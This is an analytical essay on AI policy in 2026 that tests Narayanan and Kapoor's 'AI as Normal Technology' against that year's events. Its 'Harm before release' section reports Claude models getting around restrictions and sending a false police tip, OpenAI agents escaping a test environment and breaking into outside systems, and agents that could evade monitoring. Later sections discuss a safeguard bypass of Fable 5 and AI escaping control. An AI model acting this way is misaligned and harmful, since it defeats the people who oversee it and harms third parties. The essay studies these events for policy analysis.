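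One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many changes work together without making anything else worse. Another is that each extra agent adds less than the one before. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Letting the agents choose their own tasks wouldn't help much, since copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related worry about human researchers, pointing to a study of more than a billion citations which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. Thousands of near-identical AI researchers could make that problem worse.

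Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, followed by no takeoff, so a doubled pace this year fits both his forecast and his opponents'. METR found no bottleneck, which counts somewhat against him. But that finding covers only the coming year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The present evidence resembles the second year in the table, when the rows barely differ.

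### Narayanan's four kinds of progress

In his July keynote, Narayanan objected to a common assumption that recursive self-improvement would lead almost automatically to humanlike AI and then to superintelligence. He called this view "a little bit silly" and separated four kinds of progress, none of which implies any other:

- Recursive self-improvement: an AI system builds its own successor. This could mean very little, such as trying out thousands of small changes and keeping those that work, which researchers have automated for years. Or it could mean replacing the creativity of everyone in the world who contributes to AI research, which is hundreds of thousands of people.
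- Humanlike AI: a system matches people across the range of mental abilities, including creativity.
- Economically transformative AI: a system can do enough valuable work to change the economy. Narayanan thinks today's models already could, once people have dealt with the obstacles outside the laboratory over a couple of decades.
- Superintelligence: a system goes far beyond what people can do. Narayanan thinks the main obstacles to this are outside the laboratory too. Curing a disease requires clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients. For other tasks there may be no room to improve. Nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent they are, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow too quickly.

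Anthropic largely agrees with him about the economy. Favaro and Clark write that even full self-improvement would not immediately change how factories, markets or elections work, and that for most people the bottlenecks would still determine how fast things change.

The separation is less reassuring about misalignment, because a dangerous system would not need all four. Narayanan expects self-improvement to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a model faster. Breaking into a server and copying a file to another machine are also tasks of this kind, because the attempt either works or fails, and getting past a monitor often is too. A system could therefore become extremely good at escaping control while remaining mediocre at literature and unable to help cure cancer.

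Narayanan also argues, more politically, that society should refuse to let AI run companies and hire and fire people, rather than rely on alignment to make this safe. He thinks a world run this way would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned. He hopes that people equipped with AI will stay ahead of AI acting alone. This is a sensible goal, but a company can lose control of its research without deciding to put an AI in charge. Anthropic reports that its people can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. Human review is now the bottleneck, so a competitor that dropped it would move faster.

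### Creativity and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Narayanan's main example of the gap between AI and people was creativity. AI remains much better at tasks with checkable results than at other tasks, and he called creativity the epitome of an uncheckable one. He granted a few exceptions in narrow fields of mathematics, but language models seemed to him nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" when a scientist finds a surprising connection between seemingly unrelated problems.

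Narayanan offered some hypotheses about the reason. People seem to build their ideas from a few basic concepts that they can combine in endless ways, and limited memory may force them to find such efficient ideas. People can also improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it, which today's models don't do, so someone who sleeps on a problem may be better able to solve it the next day. He stressed that these hypotheses need testing, and his group is giving AI agents a few thousand dollars each to work on research problems that human teams have solved but not yet published.

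In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures of analysis, as OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month, an OpenAI model determined how quickly the time needed to multiply two large grids of numbers must grow with their size. Many experts had expected a different answer, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

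Narayanan's July claim about creativity is out of date in mathematics, because it is hard to argue that none of this took creativity. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, another problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that the main ideas were generated entirely by AI. Aaronson (2026) describes their paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

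Narayanan's distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks has held up better. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable form, and OpenAI had the local smoothing proof in that form a day after its model found it. The distinction therefore implies that AI should progress fastest in mathematics. But Narayanan mistakenly classed all creativity as uncheckable. Coming up with an idea for a proof is creative, yet a developer can train a model to have better ideas by rewarding those that lead to a correct proof.

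Results in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in literature. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but Lambert points out that people don't always find a model with lower error more useful. The choice of which problem to work on is even harder to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but it is less clear that progress has sped up at all on tasks whose results are hard to check. Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through big ideas, which arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If they are right, AI could speed up most of the research without having any big ideas itself, though progress would still slow down whenever the field needed one.

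### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their self-interest. Both abilities matter for misalignment because a system that could predict its overseers' decisions, or persuade one of them to switch off a monitor, would be much harder to control.

The strongest evidence so far on AI persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The paper found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

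Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

Neither result contradicts the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted experiments with charitable gifts, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. A proper test would have an AI try to talk people into something that harms them, which few ethics committees would allow. But the donation result weakens the idea behind the prediction, that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. The condition about self-interest also gives an AI company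 little protection, because an engineer who grants an agent wider access after it makes a good case probably believes that this will help her own work.

The argument for a human ceiling is stronger for forecasting. Researchers commonly score a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². A more skilled forecaster can reduce only the second term. If an event has a 70% chance, an AI that knew this exactly would score 0.21 on average and a person who said 60% would score 0.22, so the AI would hardly beat the person.

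However, the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had read every local newspaper in the country might know enough to put the same election at 95%, and would then expect to score about 0.05. AI can read far more than any team of people, so the limit for AI may be well below the limit for humans.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, its regularly updated test of forecasting. The trend suggested that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Companies have released several generations of models since the report, so it is a poor guide to who is ahead now. Even a tie would be consistent with the prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than trained people.

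### Harm before release

Two incidents in 2026 test the premise that harm arises at deployment, because they involved models that companies were testing or using internally.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work, including on sites run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, where it ended up as spam. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

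In the other incident, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into outside systems. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, calls it the "OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident". Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

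If "deployment" means release to customers, these incidents refute the premise, although the harm was small. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company deploys a model whenever it lets the model act on real systems, even for a test. The claim would still have substance, because it would imply that an unused model harms nobody and that a company can prevent trouble by controlling what a model can access.

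But the wider definition covers much of what people normally call development. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused, a model attempts tasks, often by running programs, and learns from the results, so it is already acting during training. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring these training runs when METR began its test, and that agents had several ways to avoid the monitoring that did exist. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

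Under the wider definition, the premise also loses most of its usefulness, which came from the many chances society would have to step in between a new capability and its effects. When a company tests an agent on its own computers, no customer can refuse it, no hospital board or licensing office can delay it, and the company alone decides what the agent can access. The premise could still be true as a claim about causes, but it would no longer show that regulators can leave development alone.

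Narayanan and Kapoor expect an organisation to stop using a system that misbehaves. Both companies soon restricted theirs, but neither abandoned them. When OpenAI added further security restrictions to its Astra model in August, the computing power researchers used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but increased use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. A company can therefore respond responsibly to a fault in one model and still do nearly as much research as before.

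### What a speculative risk requires

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative and compare it to the asteroid YR4. They are describing the kind of uncertainty, not how likely the risk is. A 2% chance that YR4 would hit was still a good reason for astronomers to keep tracking it.

The incidents of 2026 are observations of this sort. They are some evidence that capable agents will get around restrictions that block a task, but they give little support to the further claim that an agent would pursue its own ends for months and resist attempts to stop it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who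 now works at METR, believes Anthropic has passed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

The comparison with an asteroid is limited because outsiders have less access to evidence about AI. Any observatory could track YR4, whereas an AI company owns both the model and most of the tools for measuring it. A deceptive model, unlike an asteroid, might also behave differently when tested. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme case of self-improvement may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and adds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.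 These figures would help, particularly if outsiders could verify them.

Until someone can make these observations independently, calling the risk "speculative" is a weak reason to give it low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resolving the uncertainty before taking drastic measures, which works only if it is resolved before the harm occurs. Proposals to slow AI development are partly attempts to gain more time to do this.

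### Misalignment under fast diffusion and a capability jump

If today's models spread through the economy within four years, incidents like the false police tip would become common. The argument that organisations trust AI only after it has proved reliable would fail in many places, as it nearly has at OpenAI, where agents came to work more hours than people within one summer. But a catastrophe would require a system that can keep control while people try to take it back, and wider use does not give a model that ability. Defenders would have the same models, and more users would find more faults. The conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely would therefore mostly hold. It would be weakest where organisations had come to depend on AI, since a bank or power company that could no longer run without its agents could not simply switch them off.

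A capability jump would weaken the conclusion much more, because it would undermine the claim that developers can keep up with their models. The jump would probably happen inside a company first, and the new model could be writing code for its successor on the day it finished training, however slowly everyone else adopted it.

People would also have less time to check the AI's work. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-days to each human day, a researcher who spent half of each day reviewing would have about 77 minutes to check each agent-day of work. If a new model did ten times as much work in the same time, she would have less than eight minutes to check the same amount, so she would have to leave most of the checking to another AI. Anthropic already uses a Claude reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

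Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can be safe because people can control it without first solving alignment. When AI does the checking, control depends on whether the checker is trustworthy, which is also an alignment problem. A developer could use an older, weaker model it has good reason to trust as the checker, if such a model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic gave this question to a group of Claude agents in April 2026 and measured how much of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's full ability they could close. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

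## Government responses to frontier AI in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare society for the harms of AI instead of controlling who may build or obtain powerful models. But the fastest government action of 2026 restricted access to models. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, three days after their release.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

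In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use Marchant and Stevens's four approaches to governing a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. They doubt that risk analysis and precaution suit AI, because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. They consider liability more suitable, but courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They favour resilience, which prepares society for accidents and attacks, and for shocks such as the theft of a model or a sudden increase in attackers' capabilities.

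Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments cannot enforce such limits for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to watch ever more people and computers. Limits would also leave fewer companies in the market. If many products relied on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

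"AI as Normal Technology" also objects on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It further argues that a government cannot settle the matter by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would do. Nobody has similar past cases to count or a precise model to calculate from, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

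They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- General strength: protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
- Capacity: funding research on risks, hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers and cooperating internationally.
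- Specific defences: early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Wide availability: open release of models, competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one.

"AI as Normal Technology" expresses the hope that people on all sides can support all its policy proposals except wide availability of AI. Even a cautious recommendation of wide availability conflicts with the paper's own test, that a policy should not do great harm if the assumptions behind it are wrong, because open release could do great harm if the paper is wrong about superintelligence. One reply is that restrictions fail the same test, because concentrating AI in a few companies does harm if AI is normal. But mistaken restrictions are easier to correct, because a government can lift them, whereas nobody can recall a model that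 thousands of people have downloaded.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), no government had previously used export controls to govern access to an AI model.

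The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for some export, with immediate effect. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

It is doubtful that export controls can cover a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to all foreigners. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but that statute doesn't make using a model an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users never see the model's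 code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department could reply that rivals copy models by collecting huge numbers of their answers, but its own rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

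The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the method narrow and the flaws minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that would remain available despite an order to an American company.

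Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the directive denied attackers very little. Defenders using Mythos 5 lost access for at least two weeks, as did companies that had built Fable 5 into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned those companies to expect interruptions. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that central control creates single points of failure, and in this case one letter cut off access for customers worldwide.

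The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. In return, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Most of these promises would fit among the resilience measures that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends, but the directive secured them through a private bargain with one company, which binds nobody else.

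At a July House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that no rule required them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

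### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was slow to take effect. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. The time from proposal to enforcement was five years and four months, slightly longer than the five years that the earlier example of regulators and the S-shaped curve assumed would pass before a rule had any effect.

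Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due on the same day in August, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027. Its rules for models arrived on time. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the reverse, because they think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. However, they might not regret every part of the delay, since they think it may be a mistake to label whole fields high-risk. A field like insurance includes both automated decisions about people and harmless jobs like reading scanned text.

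The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns the break-ins by AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the case in October. The Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for more information, and the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

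The Commission may lack the authority to act when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers before its release. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers a company's own tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Such an exemption makes sense if harm arises only when a company puts a product on the market.

### What governments did for resilience

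A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It told federal agencies to strengthen their cybersecurity, use AI more for defence and coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026) reports that the Treasury is to form a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Developers can also choose to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

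All of this is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it is modest. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order created no mandatory rules and was a reduced version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. An executive order also cannot appropriate money, which schools and small hospitals need most to repair their software. Kessler's bureau, meanwhile, has asked Congress to raise its budget for enforcing export controls from $122 million to $301 million.

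The framework for showing models to the government soon became less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. When Fable 5 returned, the Commerce Secretary described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A company that wants to launch on time will probably treat this process as a licensing requirement.

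### Extraordinary intervention

Thompson published his essay in May, before the order and the directive. He thinks the unforeseen abilities of new models could force governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He is also concerned about recursive self-improvement, and writes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into more powerful machines. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement will arrive by 2028.

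Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines an extraordinary intervention as one that restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention can have these features to different degrees, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The table applies their criteria to three of the measures above.

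| Measure | Before demonstrated harm? | Burdens others? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Showing models to the government before release | Yes | Slightly, while it is voluntary | Partly, by executive order |
| EU inquiries into the break-ins | No | No, the companies ran the agents | No |

The EU inquiries target AI developers but are not extraordinary in this sense. Whether to regulate developers is therefore a separate question from whether to treat AI as abnormal, although the two are often confused in the argument about nonproliferation.

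Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the world restricted nuclear weapons. That took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas AI models have no equivalent. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* likewise objects to the June directive, arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They fear that restrictions on AI would have to keep expanding, first to open-weight models and then to researchers who move abroad, and they ask supporters where the restrictions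 would stop.

Thompson's worry still applies where an ability appears suddenly, because a society can prepare specific defences only against dangers it has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions can delay wide access to a new capability by a few months at most. In the earlier patching example, a three-month head start helped an organisation that patches in 70 days far more than one that takes 200. A short restriction can therefore help considerably, but mostly organisations that are already fairly resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this, writing that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

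### Do institutions adapt?

In the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor try to explain the American government's underwhelming record on resilience. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. They argue that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive branch may be able to restrict AI companies on its own. They add that restrictions are morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

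The year's events fit that explanation well.

| Action | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | One US department | 3 days from the model's release |
| EU questions about the break-ins | The Commission's AI Office | About 3 months from the incidents |
| EU power to enforce rules on general-purpose models | The Commission, the Parliament and the member states | 5 years and 4 months from the proposal |

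Governments can react to AI within days, but only through measures that a single office can order. No office can provide ten thousand schools with competent security staff just by ordering it.

The poor record of institutional adaptation does not weaken the case for recommending it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the record as a reason to try harder, warning that policymakers will otherwise be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. But the 2025 essay also relies on a forecast that institutions will adapt, because its reassurance about accidents, races and misuse depends on somebody building the defences. The forecast has some support for accidents and races, at least in industries like robotaxis where one regulator already has power over a few companies. It has much less support for misuse, where the defences depend on thousands of organisations with little money. Narayanan and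 Kapoor attribute the poor record to obstacles that have built up in American government over decades, which gives no reason to expect better adaptation soon.

In his Jotwell review, the legal scholar Paul Ohm objects that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience as a catch-all and pay too little attention to concentrated power. He is sympathetic to their view but finds their proposals mild. He argues that the companies and investors who profit from AI can resist any policy that reduces their market share, so research funding and warning systems do not address the root of the problem. This resistance also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because it adds opponents to institutional adaptation, which they already describe as slow.

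### Military AI and races between states

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw much American rhetoric about racing China to build AI models, but no comparable rush to adopt them. They argue that a country that adopts AI carelessly mostly harms itself. This argument does not cover military AI, and neither does the EU AI Act.

"AI as Normal Technology" omits military AI, which matters because the paper's argument does not carry over to it. When a weapon selects the wrong target, the victims may live in another country, and a general who fears losing a war may accept risks that no hospital would. The paper's nuclear comparison supports this, since countries raced to build nuclear weapons.

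The US military already shows signs of haste in adopting AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that set a target of putting the newest AI models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Few hospitals could evaluate a model in that time. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products. Anthropic had refused to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to The Batch's *Restoration of Claude Fable 5, Gemini's Video Dev Engine*. "AI as Normal Technology" relies elsewhere on customers and governments to push developers towards safety, but in this case the government was the customer and punished a developer for keeping a safeguard. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth welcomed the June directive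 as proof that the Pentagon had been right, and that Anthropic was still fighting the label in court.

This is evidence of pressure to adopt quickly, not of how well the systems work or what other countries' armed forces are doing. There is clearer evidence of a race to build models, which nonproliferation may intensify. The Batch argues that countries that see Washington cut off access to the best models have a strong incentive to develop their own or find less restrictive suppliers. The self-improvement that worries Thompson would strengthen that incentive, because the first country to achieve it might gain a lasting advantage.

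### Policies that both camps support

Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to the subject of weapons in the Asterisk article they wrote with three authors of *AI 2027*. All five agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and their examples include nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. They also agree on several policies:

- Fund research on alignment, and meanwhile treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
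- Require developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe.
- Have independent auditors evaluate models regularly, during training as well as at the end.
- Strengthen protection for whistleblowers and for outside safety researchers.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Encourage useful AI to spread through the economy, without forcing it into everything.

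The main disagreement behind the list is over whether AI can be controlled without being aligned. The co-authors from *AI 2027* expect such control to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The list is still demanding. Auditing a model during training means inspecting its development long before any customer uses it, which goes beyond the 2025 essay's emphasis on regulating use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposal would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

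If a company needs *g* months to build each much stronger model and must then wait *w* months before starting on the next, its pace falls to *g*/(*g* + *w*) of what it would have been without the waiting period.

| Months to build each model | Pace with a two-month wait | Pace with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 86% | 80% |
| 6 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% |

The wait has little effect while progress is slow but greatly slows progress if self-improvement takes off. A government therefore wouldn't have to decide in advance whether the superintelligence view is correct. The figures exaggerate the slowdown, because engineers would keep working with the older model during the wait.

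Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons to object to the rule, which restricts companies before anyone has shown harm and would need inspectors who can tell which model helped to build which. It would also weaken the leading companies if rivals abroad did not wait, since Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are only months ahead of what anyone can download. But it would concentrate AI less than a licence would, because it delays only companies that have just built something much stronger than before. If Congress passed it, it would also satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for normal lawmaking.

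### Policy under fast diffusion and a capability jump

| Policy | If AI spreads fast | If capabilities jump |
|---|---|---|
| Helping schools, hospitals and utilities repair their software | Sound and more urgent | Sound, but only if it is done beforehand |
| Rules for particular uses, such as hiring | Sound if they start on time | Little help before organisations adopt the new model |
| Transparency and audits inside AI companies | Sound | Sound and much more important |
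| Open release of the most powerful models | Mostly sound | Unsafe until someone has tested them |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Little effect either way | Sound if rivals wait too |
| Withdrawing a model after its release | Increasingly disruptive | Useful only if rivals have nothing similar |

Fast diffusion would leave the preference for resilience intact but make delaying regulation more harmful. The EU, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk applications by about 16 months. If 10% of potential users had adopted such an application at the start of that delay, 13% would have adopted it by the end if adoption took twenty years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 32% if it took four years. Withdrawing a model would also do more damage once hospitals and banks relied on it, so governments would need milder powers, such as ordering a developer to switch off one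 function.

If AI capabilities jumped, it would be unwise to reject every form of nonproliferation, since even a temporary restriction could give defenders time. But a government could impose a restriction fairly only if a law already set out the grounds, the evidence and the time limit. Anthropic asked for such a law on the day it lost Fable 5. If Congress started writing the law after a jump, it would take far longer than the few months a restriction can give defenders.
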